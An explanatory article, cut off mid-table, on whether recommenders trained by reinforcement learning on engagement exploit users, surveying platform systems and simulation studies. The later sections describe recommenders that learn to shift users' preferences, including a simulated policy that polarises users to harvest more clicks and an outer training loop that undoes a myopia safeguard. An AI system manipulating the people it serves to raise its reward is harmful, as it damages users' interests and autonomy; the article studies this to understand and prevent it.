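# Whether reinforcement learning on user engagement exploits human psychology, and what the evidence shows

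## What does it mean to say that a recommender exploits its users?

A recommender is a system that chooses which videos, posts, songs, news articles or other items a person sees on an online service, and in what order. Recommenders fill the home page of YouTube and the feeds of Facebook and Instagram. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, singles out TikTok as a platform that runs almost entirely on its algorithm.

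Companies judge these systems largely by engagement, meaning observable use of the service, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and return visits. Retention refers to whether and how soon a user comes back. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, platforms tune their feeds for long sessions, engagement and frequent return visits because these are proxies for the attention they sell to advertisers.

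Critics say that recommenders trained on user engagement learn to exploit predictable features of human attention and habit, while defenders say they learn what people like. Much of the dispute arises because people have different systems in mind and mean different things by "exploit". The most specific version of the criticism concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and adjusts to increase the total reward it collects over time.

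### How reinforcement learning would run a video feed

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the standard definition of reinforcement learning (RL). An RL system starts with a reward function and a discount factor, and works out a policy that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

In a feed of short videos, the system must pick the next clip each time a user, Mara, swipes. The state is whatever the system has on record about her at that point. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) gives a typical form, a table of clicks in each content category over the last hour, the last six hours, the last day and so on. The action is the clip, or batch of clips, that the system shows. The reward is a number that scores her response, such as the seconds she watches.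 Her response also changes the record, so the next choice starts from a new state. The policy is the rule that maps states to clips, and training shifts it towards choices that have tended to be followed by more reward.

The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future reward counts against immediate reward. If the rewards from successive clips are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the system tries to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

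Suppose a comedy clip would hold Mara for 40 seconds, and the clip after it for another 40. The first part of a serial would hold her for only 30 seconds, but the second part would then hold her for 60. If the recommender weights the second clip by γ, the comedy is worth 40 + 40γ and the serial 30 + 60γ. A myopic recommender has γ = 0, so it maximises only the next response and picks the comedy. When γ is above 0.5, the recommender picks the serial, giving up 10 seconds now for 20 later.

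Nothing here is sinister yet, since Mara may love the serial. But the reward counts only seconds watched, so it would be the same if the serial were replaced by a clip that made her uneasy about her body and therefore more willing to watch the next one about dieting.

The record of clicks does not include a user's reasons for clicking. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a platform and click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicks because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, although an article on federal politics would probably interest only Alice.

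### Ranking and interface design are different things

Most descriptions of social media feeds concern engagement-prediction ranking, which is simpler than RL. It orders items by a model's forecast of clicks, watch time and other responses, without planning ahead. AI Snake Oil's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* describes feeds as the output of predictions about what people will most likely engage with. Such a ranker would give Mara the comedy. A contextual bandit falls between this kind of ranking and RL. It learns by trying items and observing the response, but usually doesn't consider how one choice affects later ones.

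Interface design is a third matter. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it, infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, and push notifications prompt people to return to the app. These features work with any ordering of the items, including a list of friends' posts by date.

Public debate conflates the three. The European Commission's February press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender as features of one "addictive design". The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), summarising the case in May, traced the risk to both recommender systems and "engagement-maximising interfaces". In the United States, Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* quotes a description of the lawsuit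 as an attack on algorithms, infinite scroll, notifications and "engagement loops".

In November 2026, the European Commission issued a new preliminary finding about TikTok's recommender itself, which officials distinguished from questions of notifications and endless scrolling, as Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. The Commission's complaint, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, is that the feed shows users more of whatever kind of content they interact with, even when it is about sadness or body image. A simple engagement ranker would behave this way, and an RL system might too. One official told reporters that the investigators' tests had not really needed access to the exact algorithm, so the finding does not establish which of the two TikTok runs.

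### Where the charge comes from

The older source of the claim that recommenders exploit their users is a comparison with gambling, which Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, made popular in his essay "How Technology Is Hijacking Your Mind". In a passage reproduced on NowComment, Harris likened scrolling through Instagram to playing a slot machine to see which photo comes next. He told Big Think that a player pulls a lever and sometimes gets a reward, and that the more variable the reward, the more addictive the machine. As an example, he told PBS that Twitter waited two to three seconds before showing people how many new notifications they had.

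In *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm?* (Desmarais, 2026), Natasha Schüll of New York University compares social media platforms to slot machines because both deliver unpredictable rewards and rapid feedback. Christian Montag, a professor of cognitive and brain sciences at the University of Macau, adds that something new arrives on TikTok about every 15 seconds. A viewer who finds the current clip dull can still expect the next one to be better.

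Whether feeds build habits in this way is a question for experiments. But even if Harris's comparison to slot machines holds, it doesn't require a system that learns. A slot machine pays out at random and has no model of the player, and a feed of friends' posts sorted by date is unpredictable too. An RL system might strengthen the effect by learning how far apart to space the good clips, but Harris's argument doesn't depend on that additional claim.

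Russell's argument, from *Human Compatible* (2019), does need a system that learns. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021), a forum post, quotes the passage at length. A system rewarded for clicks can look for items that each user likes, but Russell argues that it can do better by changing the user. Predictable users are easier to supply with items they will click on, and he wrote that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. To use invented numbers, an undecided reader might click on half of the political items in a feed, and a committed partisan on nine in ten of those from one side. A system that can turn the first reader into the second collects more reward. In RL terms, the user is part of the environment, so the algorithm learns to modify "the state of its environment—in this case, the user's mind".

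Russell attributed very large consequences to this, including the resurgence of fascism. He was more careful about the evidence in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), where he described a "chain of content" that makes people more susceptible to whatever comes next, through small nudges hundreds of times a day. He qualified this as true "according to the mathematical models that we've built", and said that the companies hold the facts that would settle the matter.

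zdgroff, whose forum post quoted Russell, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described but doubted that existing ones did, because making a person more predictable is hard. Any gain from it would probably be lost in the noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already click on. zdgroff also distinguished changing what people want from giving them new information. A recommender that introduces someone to a new channel may gain many later views without changing that person's tastes.

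A commenter in the same thread offered a simpler explanation of extreme feeds: people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them. The content may still radicalise them, but as a by-product. The commenter proposed a thought experiment to distinguish the two accounts. Suppose extreme content did not make anyone's views more predictable. If training would still produce a system that serves it, Russell's mechanism doesn't explain the feed.

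### The case for engagement

The defence begins from revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. In February 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told a Los Angeles jury of his basic assumption that "if something is valuable, people will use it more" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). The Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* reports that he also described time spent as a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable.

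There are good reasons to treat engagement as evidence of what people want. People have to give up time to watch a video, but they can tell a survey that they prefer documentaries without giving up anything. Engagement data also cover nearly every choice people make on a service, which no questionnaire could do. When asked directly, most people seem content to keep the system they have. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries in which only one in five would switch off personalised recommendations if they could.

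The defence also argues that people leave a service they regret using. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that it does a company no good in the long run to profit from decisions that are bad for people's well-being. In the video feed, a misleading clip adds seconds of viewing today but reduces return visits next month, and a recommender with a high γ and a reward for retention would take that loss into account. On this view, RL corrects some of the faults of optimising for clicks. Russell's worry and Mosseri's reassurance therefore both depend on the recommender looking ahead.

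The two sides disagree about what people do when they regret their use. Mosseri's argument works if regret leads them to leave, but not if they keep scrolling despite it, as the word "addictive" suggests. Mark Lanier, the plaintiff's lawyer in Los Angeles, raised this issue when he asked Zuckerberg whether people tend to use a thing more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg answered, adding that he didn't think it applied. The jury later found for the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, and as of May 2026 Meta was asking for the ruling to be overturned. Lanier's question remains awkward for both sides because use would rise whether a service became more valuable or more compulsive.

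### A definition, and five links

Exploitation, as the word is used from here on, means raising engagement through a predictable feature of attention or habit when the user, informed and on reflection, would not endorse the extra use. (RL textbooks use "exploitation" for something else, the choice of whichever action has paid best so far.)

Under this definition, a feed that doubles Mara's watch time by finding her better cooking videos doesn't exploit her, because it serves an interest of hers. A habit of checking the news each morning is predictable and may raise use, but the definition excludes it for the many people who would endorse it. The definition doesn't require clinical addiction, which Mosseri denies social media can cause. It doesn't require intent either. Schüll, a critic, thinks the companies probably set out to optimise engagement, not to addict anyone.

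The last condition is the hardest to apply. One model, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, divides each user into an impulsive self, who chooses now, and a reflective self, who may regret the choice later. But Russell pointed out that when a feed changes people's views, they may sincerely approve of the new ones. He also conceded that some change is welcome, since education and even newspapers change what people want. Distinguishing exploitation from serving a preference is therefore a separate problem.

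The full charge, that RL on engagement exploits human psychology, breaks into five links:

1. Platforms train the recommenders they actually deploy by RL, with engagement as the reward.
2. What those systems learn tracks regularities of attention and habit, such as the pull of novelty or of an unfinished story, and goes beyond a map of each user's interests.
3. Acting on this raises use, or produces a preference shift, a change in what users want that the recommender's choices have caused.
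4. Users, informed and on reflection, would not endorse the result.
5. RL is responsible, in the sense that simpler ranking or the interface alone would not have done the same.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. If the second, third and fourth hold without the first and fifth, users have a real grievance, but it is against engagement ranking or infinite scroll. Which remedy makes sense depends on where the problem lies. In February the Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender. In November it wanted recommendations to put what users explicitly ask for ahead of signals such as viewing time. Someone who blames forward planning might instead lower the discount factor γ, but if Mosseri is right about the long run, that would make the feed worse.

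## Do platforms train their recommenders by reinforcement learning, and what do they reward?

Some platforms train their recommenders by reinforcement learning. The fullest public account comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose engineers publish their rewards, discount factors and live test results. The usual alternative is still to rank items by predicted engagement, and *RecoMind* (2025) describes traditional recommenders as typically greedy one-step models.

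### How RLUR rewards return visits

People return to an app after watching many videos, so it is hard to attribute the return to any one of them. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes RLUR, the RL system Kuaishou uses to address this problem. RLUR keeps the company's existing prediction models and learns how much weight to give each prediction.

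Each time Mara's app asks for more videos, four things happen:

1. Eight models score every candidate video on the response they predict from her: watch time, a short view, a long view, a like, a follow, a forward, a comment and a visit to the creator's page.
2. The policy reads the state, which includes her age, gender and location, her past behaviour, and the videos from her last three requests with her responses to them. It then outputs eight weights, each between 0 and 4.
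3. The system multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and shows the six videos with the highest totals.
4. Mara watches, and the system records her watch time and interactions. When she leaves and later returns, it also records how long she was away.

The policy influences which video wins only by choosing the weights on the eight scores. In an invented example with just two of those scores, a comedy clip gets 0.8 for watch time and 0.1 for a follow, and an episode of a serial gets 0.6 and 0.3. The comedy wins by 1.7 to 1.5 if the weights are 2 and 1, but the serial wins by 1.5 to 1.1 if they are 1 and 3.

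Let T₁ be the gap between the end of Mara's first session and the start of her second, T₂ the next gap, and so on. The policy tries to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

with γ = 0.95. The discount applies from one session to the next and not within a session, so the fifteenth gap still counts about half as much as the first. This is planning over a long horizon by the standards of a video feed.

Because return times arrive late and depend on many things besides the feed, Cai and colleagues give the policy a second goal, an immediate reward equal to the seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. They weight the two goals equally in training and include a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They also train separate policies for very active and less active users, whose habits differ.

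Cai and colleagues treat retention as a sign of satisfaction. Adam Mosseri defended Instagram on similar grounds, but he was talking about whether people stay or leave, while RLUR's reward depends on how soon they come back. Someone who checks the app every ten minutes therefore produces more reward than someone who enjoys it once each evening.

In the live test, Cai and colleagues randomly split users between RLUR and the cross-entropy method, an older way of tuning ranking weights that samples many settings and moves towards the ones that do best. After about 100 days, the RLUR group opened the app 0.450% more often. Daily users were up 0.2%, next-day retention 0.053% and seven-day retention 0.063%. The engineers regard a rise of 0.1% in daily users, or 0.01% in retention, as statistically significant on such platforms. Kuaishou fully launched RLUR. For someone who opens the app ten times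 a day, a 0.45% increase is about one extra visit every three weeks.

The evidence is less clear on how much of this came from looking ahead. In a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs, simulated users returned after 2.001 days on average with a stripped-down RLUR that counted only the next gap between visits (γ = 0), and after 1.961 days with γ = 0.9, an improvement of 2%. The average was 1.892 days with the full system and 2.036 with the cross-entropy method. In the live app, Cai and colleagues found that γ = 0.95 worked better than other values, but they don't say by how much.

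Later gains have been smaller still. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *AURO*, compared a successor with RLUR for two weeks on a short-video platform, with about 25 million active users a day. Seven-day return rates rose by roughly 0.014% and time in the app by 0.026%. Kuaishou has also tried RL in search. *SaFRO* (2026) uses it to combine ranking scores, and estimates next-day returns with a simulator before testing on live users.

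The exception is a system that rewards spending. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) treat each viewer-creator pair as a relationship that can progress from clicks to follows to gifts, which viewers pay for. Their policy moves a creator's items up or down in a viewer's feed according to the expected value of the pair's later interactions. From July to October 2024, they tested it on the live-streaming feed of Kwai, Kuaishou's international app, with more than 20 million users in the treatment group. Revenue rose by 38.64%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%, and the number of people sending gifts each week rose by 5.37%.

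Revenue grew much faster than the number of givers, so the average giver probably spent more. The reward for a gift is the same whether or not the viewer later regrets it. When Li and colleagues targeted watch time instead on Kuaishou's short-video feed, daily use of the app rose by only 0.083%.

### OneRec rewards the video, not the return

OneRec, a newer Kuaishou system, can replace most of a conventional ranker, while RLUR adjusts one. OneRec gives each video a short code and generates the code of the next video to show piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence. It was serving 25% of the traffic by the time of the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025).

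The second version learns from play time. Because raw play time would favour long videos, the OneRec team compares each play with the same user's past plays of videos of similar length. If Mara watches 50 seconds of a one-minute video, the system finds where 50 seconds ranks among those past plays. It then ranks these scores across a batch of training examples. A video in the top quarter earns +1, a video that its viewer marked with "dislike" earns −1, and the system leaves the rest out of training.

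OneRec-V2 is trained by RL, but it hardly plans ahead, so it is closer to a contextual bandit than to RLUR. The +1 depends on how long Mara watched this video, not on whether she returned the next day. The OneRec team acknowledge that they use a rule to link short-term and long-term returns and do not let the model optimise long-term value directly.

In a one-week test on Kuaishou and Kuaishou Lite, which together have 400 million daily users, OneRec-V2 raised time in the app by 0.467% and 0.741% over the first OneRec. Both versions use RL, and OneRec-V2 also has a new architecture, so these gains don't isolate the effect of RL. Kuaishou's engineers tested that effect more directly by running the first version with and without RL on a learned preference score. The RL added 0.26% and 0.22% to time in the app.

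OneRec-V2 also reduced views of "cold-start" videos, those with little viewing history. When it handled every request from a separate test group, these views fell by 45% on the main app and 37% on Kuaishou Lite, while comments on the main app rose by 29%. The OneRec team call the drop a critical challenge.

They justify using play time by saying that user feedback signals "directly reflect real user preferences", whereas a policy can exploit the quirks of a learned reward model to score well without improving anything. Real feedback avoids that problem, but a long play shows a preference only in the sense that Mara chose to keep watching. Comparing the play with her own history corrects for the length of the clip but doesn't measure whether she was glad to have watched it.

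Pressing the "dislike" button is closer to a considered judgement, but people rarely do it. In a sample of 1.2 million interactions from Xue and colleagues' platform, users gave this kind of negative feedback about once in every 880 interactions. If its users are similar, OneRec trains on more than 200 positive examples for every negative one.

*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2027) describes a later version of Kuaishou's design for Kwai in Brazil, where this kind of generation supplies 57% of the videos people see. This version has separate components for separate goals, and only the one for watch time learns by RL. In a seven-day test, the new components together raised use of the app by 0.37% and seven-day retention by 0.19%. RL's contribution looks small. In an offline test of how much of users' watch time the retrieved videos captured, the RL component scored 0.2031,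 against 0.1999 for a version that learned from videos watched past 12 seconds.

Another Kuaishou system gets a similar effect without RL training. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator unchanged and adds a second model that predicts clicks, gifts or other business goals. As the generator chooses a video, the second model makes options with higher predicted rewards more likely. If P is the generator's probability for an option and R is its predicted reward, the new probability is proportional to P × exp(R/β). A smaller β gives the reward more influence.

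They write that they do this because the generator may assign a video a high probability because of "user inertia or popularity bias", whereas a business wants the extra value that its own intervention creates. This bears on the charge of exploitation, since the engineers are looking for responses that the recommendation causes rather than predicting what people would have done anyway.

### YouTube's long-term value

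*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that YouTube added REINFORCE, a standard RL algorithm, to its recommender in 2019. The state was a summary of the user's watch history, and the action was one video from a catalogue of about a million. Engineers judged the system by the time users spent watching. The policy was one of many systems that nominated videos for a separate ranker, so it did not control the feed.

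The policy also couldn't try out recommendations freely, because each trial meant showing a real video to a real person. It therefore learned mainly from logs of what other systems had recommended, with a correction for the difference between those recommendations and its own.

SlateQ, which Google researchers also published in 2019, addresses the enormous number of possible lists a recommender could show. As Li and colleagues explain, it breaks the value of a list into the sum of the values of its items, which holds under certain assumptions about how people choose. An RL system can then estimate the long-run value of each video instead of each list.

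Two papers from 2026 show that RL is now part of YouTube's main systems. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step design that combines engagement prediction with RL. A large "User Engagement Model" first predicts clicks, saves, dismissals and other responses. An RL policy then takes those predictions as part of its state and chooses the action, such as whether to send a notification, that maximises a reward. The paper reports deployments and experiments on notifications, the home page and the "Watch Next" sidebar.

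Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe a production ranking model that estimates the long-term value of an ordering of videos, using a reward built from what users do over a session. They say the goal is long-term user satisfaction, but recommenders "lack a clear oracle for user satisfaction", so the company has to infer it from behaviour, which is a delayed and noisy signal.

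YouTube now partly automates the search for a better reward. Agents running on Google's Gemini language models query the viewing logs, form hypotheses (for example, that videos people share also get more watch time) and write new reward functions. Other agents choose which candidates to test on live users. A candidate's success depends on top-level metrics that Wang and colleagues don't identify, so an outsider can't tell how much of "satisfaction" comes from surveys and how much from use. They also write that modern reward functions must encode "nuanced psychological concepts", such as user intent and exploration. That is compatible with serving people better, but it means the engineers aren't limiting the system to a list of topics each user likes.

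### Meta, TikTok and X mostly document weighted predictions

Facebook released an RL platform called Horizon in 2018 and used it for decisions such as whether to send a push notification. The public information about its feed concerns a scoring formula, not RL. In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, according to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021. A formula like this favours posts that start conversations or arguments.

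Recent papers on Instagram describe the same general approach with better predictions. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) splits a prediction into a baseline, such as how readily a user likes posts in general, and a part specific to this user and this post. The ranker then weights the specific part separately. Meta has launched versions of this on Instagram's Feed and Reels, and for the Reels launches it reports changes in sessions and daily users.

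Instagram has also tested planning ahead within a single list of Reels, a much shorter span than the weeks of visits RLUR considers. *LIGE-GR* (2026) estimates future value as it builds and ranks the list, so that early choices can take account of what may follow. In a seven-day test on about 3% of users, a version that took account of video length improved all four reported metrics, including likes and reshares.

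For TikTok, the best evidence on the formula is still an internal document that *The New York Times* described in December 2021. It named retention and time spent as the goals, and gave a simplified score for each video:

predicted like × value of a like + predicted comment × value of a comment + predicted play time × value of play time + predicted play × value of a play

The ranking code that X released in 2023 also scored posts by a weighted sum of predicted responses. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75, and a report −369. In January 2026, X released code for a successor that still uses a weighted sum, but the predictions come from a model derived from Grok, its language model.

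Ranking a post with these formulas involves no planning ahead. But the TikTok document and the Facebook point values are old, and neither company has published enough to rule out RL elsewhere in its system.

### Looking ahead without reinforcement learning

A formula that predicts only the next response can still serve a long-term goal, because someone chooses its weights. If a company tries many settings and keeps those that raise daily users, it is searching for whatever brings people back. Wang and colleagues at YouTube describe their work as two nested problems of this kind. The inner problem is to fit the model to a reward, and the outer one is to find the reward and design that do best on the company's top-level metrics.

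In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe Pinterest's alternative to RL, which is to look for early signs that a person will come back. They say RL remains difficult to deploy because it needs a lot of interaction data, must choose among a huge number of items, and depends on rewards that may not transfer from one part of the service to another.

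The engineers studied users who had been active on Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and moving from one image to related ones tended to precede this increase. Users who clicked lightly across many topics were less likely to become more active, once the engineers accounted for how much each person had seen.

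The engineers then rewarded recommendations for the saves, downloads and screenshots that followed later in the session, giving less weight to later actions, and penalised images that people opened and abandoned within about a second. An ordinary ranking model can learn to predict these quantities. Pinterest now uses the method on its home feed, related images, search and notifications, after tests showed gains in engagement and retention. Its engineers call the trail from image to image a "rabbit hole", a phrase that the European Commission's critics of TikTok use as an accusation.

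Pinterest uses RL for adverts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes a policy that tunes the ranking weights to maximise a reward combining estimated revenue with estimated value to the user. When the engineers removed user value from the reward, the results showed a trade-off between revenue and user satisfaction.

So RL and prediction are less distinct than people suggest in the public debate. A model that ranks videos by forecasts of a whole session's engagement can favour a video for the engagement it leads to later, which is the feature of RL that worried Stuart Russell. But such a model lacks RL's repeated cycle of trial and adjustment.

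### What each policy could learn about a person

How much tailored influence a recommender could exert depends on how far into the future its reward extends and how finely it can choose.

| System | What it chooses | What its reward covers |
|---|---|---|
| RLUR | Eight weights for each request | Gaps between many future sessions |
| Kuaishou's viewer-creator system | A weight on a creator's items | Later interactions between the same two people |
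| OneRec-V2 | The video itself | The play time of that video |
| YouTube's ranking model (2026) | The order of candidate videos | Long-term value, estimated from sessions |
| Instagram's list test | The order of one list | The current list |
| Formulas published by X and leaked from Facebook and TikTok | The order of posts or videos | The next response |

RLUR optimizes over the longest period, but it can only adjust the weights on eight predicted responses. Suppose Mara tends to come back sooner after an evening of heated comment threads. RLUR could learn to raise the weight on predicted comments for users in her state. It could not learn to follow a clip about body image with one about dieting, unless those clips stood out on the eight scores. The detailed information about Mara's tastes is in the eight models that produce those scores, and they predict only her immediate responses.

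OneRec-V2, by contrast, recommends individual videos, and the public dataset from its Brazilian successor contains 25 million of them. With that much choice, it could learn very specific patterns, for example that Mara watches unusually long when a clip withholds its ending. But its training doesn't reward it for making her easier to keep on the app tomorrow.

Among the systems in the table, YouTube's ranking model comes closest to the one Russell described, because it has a fairly long time horizon and directly controls the order of videos, though it only ranks candidates that other systems have already selected. The company papers report which metrics rose but give much less information about which patterns in a person's behaviour the policies rely on. They show that some platforms have the means to learn such patterns, but they are far from showing that the policies have learned to exploit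 them.

### Why small gains don't measure the total effect

Most of the gains in time or return visits reported here are below 1%. Each A/B test compares a new system with one that engineers have already tuned for years, so RLUR's 0.45% is the difference between two strong recommenders and doesn't show how much recommenders affect app use overall. Experiments that remove the ranking altogether address that question.

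Small gains also add up. If 20 launches each raised use by 0.3%, the total increase would be about 6%. On an app with 400 million daily users, a 0.2% increase in that number means 800,000 more people a day. An average rise of 0.45% might mean a tiny change for everyone or a large one for a small group.

RLUR's small gains over the older tuning method count against one version of the charge, that RL discovered a way to hold people's attention that earlier systems had missed entirely. Better prediction can matter at least as much as RL. *SlimPer* (2026) reports that Meta launched a model that uses thousands of past events per user to everyone on Instagram Reels and Feed, with about ten times the impact of a typical statistically significant launch.

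## Why might a system rewarded for engagement learn to change its users?

Suppose a recommender can show Mara either of two items each time she opens her feed. She always clicks on item A with probability 0.5. She clicks on item B with probability 0.3 the first three times she sees it, and with probability 0.7 after that. Showing A ten times yields 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 clicks on average, while showing B ten times yields 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.7 = 5.8. A recommender that maximizes only the next click shows A, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. A recommender that plans over all ten times shows B, even though it gets fewer clicks at the start.

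The better choice depends on how far ahead the recommender plans. After six rounds A and B have each earned 3.0 clicks, and B is ahead from the seventh. If the rounds never end and the recommender discounts future clicks by γ per round, A is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and B is worth (0.3 + 0.4γ³)/(1 − γ). B is worth more when γ³ exceeds 0.5, which means γ is above about 0.79.

As with the serial in the earlier example, the reward is the same whether B is a jazz programme that takes a few listens to enjoy or a series of health scares that leaves Mara anxious enough to keep checking.

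A recommender can also end up showing B without planning ahead. If a myopic system sometimes shows items at random to see how people respond, it will eventually show B three times. After that, B has the higher click rate, so the system switches to it.

### An incentive can be present but hidden

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for this kind of effect, in which an algorithm changes its own future inputs. A news feed can cause such a shift by changing what its readers want to click on, which is Stuart Russell's worry. It can also cause one without changing any reader's preferences, by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict and keeping the rest.

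In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In the two-item example, the incentive to show B is present in any feed longer than six rounds, but it is hidden from a recommender that learns only from the next click and never experiments.

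Making a learner myopic therefore looks like a safeguard. Krueger and colleagues tested it with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns the agent half a point more in the current round but lowers its reward in the next by a full point, so constant cooperation averages 0 per round and constant defection −0.5. An agent with γ = 0, which values only immediate reward, should defect. Defection is the desired result because it shows that the agent isn't giving up reward now to gain more later.

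Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each agent was still myopic, yet many now learned to cooperate, especially in large populations. The outer loop tended to copy agents that had cooperated earlier, because that cooperation raised their later scores.

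Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves agents between copies of the game, so the benefit of an agent's cooperation goes to whichever agent comes next. This reduced cooperation to nearly its original level.

Context swapping failed in a more realistic setting, a toy news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article always raised their interest in its topic, and how much they used the service depended on how much the top article interested them. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. With the outer loop, its accuracy improved faster, and readers' interests also moved faster and further. This extra movement appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Context swapping did not reduce it, probably because the copies of the service become different over time, so a good recommendation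 in one is a bad one in another.

Krueger and colleagues stress that the shift occurs in this environment "by construction". They found that an outer loop can enlarge the shift without changing the reward.

Companies' A/B tests and YouTube's automated search for better reward functions are also outer loops. If users stay with the same version throughout a test, and that version makes them easier to keep engaged, its test results will include the resulting gain in engagement. But a company usually compares a handful of candidates over days or weeks, which is much weaker selection than thousands of rounds of copying.

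### Polarising users in order to serve them

Kasirzadeh and Evans set out the mechanism as a causal diagram with two routes from a recommendation to a reward:

- recommendation → clicks → reward
- recommendation → the user's interests → later clicks → later reward

Designers want the system to use the first route. "User tampering" is the term for gaining reward through the second. A system can learn to tamper if changing a user's interests can raise its reward. It exploits this opportunity if its policy ever recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests. This comparison is similar to the thought experiment about extreme content in the forum thread on Russell's argument. The comparison is easy to run in a simulation, but nobody can train a recommender on real people whose interests are fixed.

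Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that shows every user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a post from either of the other sources. Posts from the opposing side make partisans more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a limit of 0.75. They based this rule loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views polarised social media users. The recommender learns by Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state.

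If the recommender showed the strong left user only left-wing posts, it would get about 12 clicks. Suppose eight right-wing posts were enough to push the user to the limit. Those eight would get only 0.8 of a click, but the remaining 22 posts, all left-wing, would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The trained recommender learned such a strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested left-wing users with centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing posts, although they clicked on few of these. It then switched to left-wing posts for the rest of the session. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it showed centrist posts to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise. It followed the same three phases with partisan users who were not included in its training.

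The strategy increased the recommender's reward surprisingly little. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a crude recommender, which picks sources at random for ten rounds and then sticks with the one that has done best, earned a similar reward. They find this more worrying, because training kept converging on the polarising policy when a less polarising one would have done about as well. A sceptic could reply that tampering barely increased the reward even in a setting designed to favour it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because about three of the ten random posts would come from the opposing side and may have polarised some users by accident.

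They also chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The result therefore shows that polarising users is the best policy in this small world, but not that a large neural network learning from noisy logs would find such a policy in the real world.

### Comparing a feed with a random one

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule for how their users would change, so they knew it exactly, whereas a platform has only its logs. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues asked whether a company could use such logs to predict, before launching a new recommender, how it would shift users' preferences.

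The researchers started with 10,000 ten-round histories logged from simulated users and trained a neural network to predict which item a user would choose next. They designed the network so that it had to estimate the user's current preferences to do this. They could then feed its predictions back into it to simulate how the same users would change under a recommender that had never been deployed. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could check the estimates against the true preferences.

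People's tastes change anyway, so Carroll and colleagues then needed a baseline. Ideally, it would show how preferences develop when people can see everything on offer and choose freely. The researchers approximated this with a recommender that picks items at random, and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". A departure from this baseline may or may not be harmful.

The simulation represents preferences as directions on a circle, and all the users started near 130°. The researchers made choices less random for users whose preferences lay around 80° and especially around 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. They also assumed that people move towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy.

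Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender on how much users engaged with the items they chose, how much the same users would have liked those items with their initial preferences, and how much they would have liked them after using the random feed instead.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
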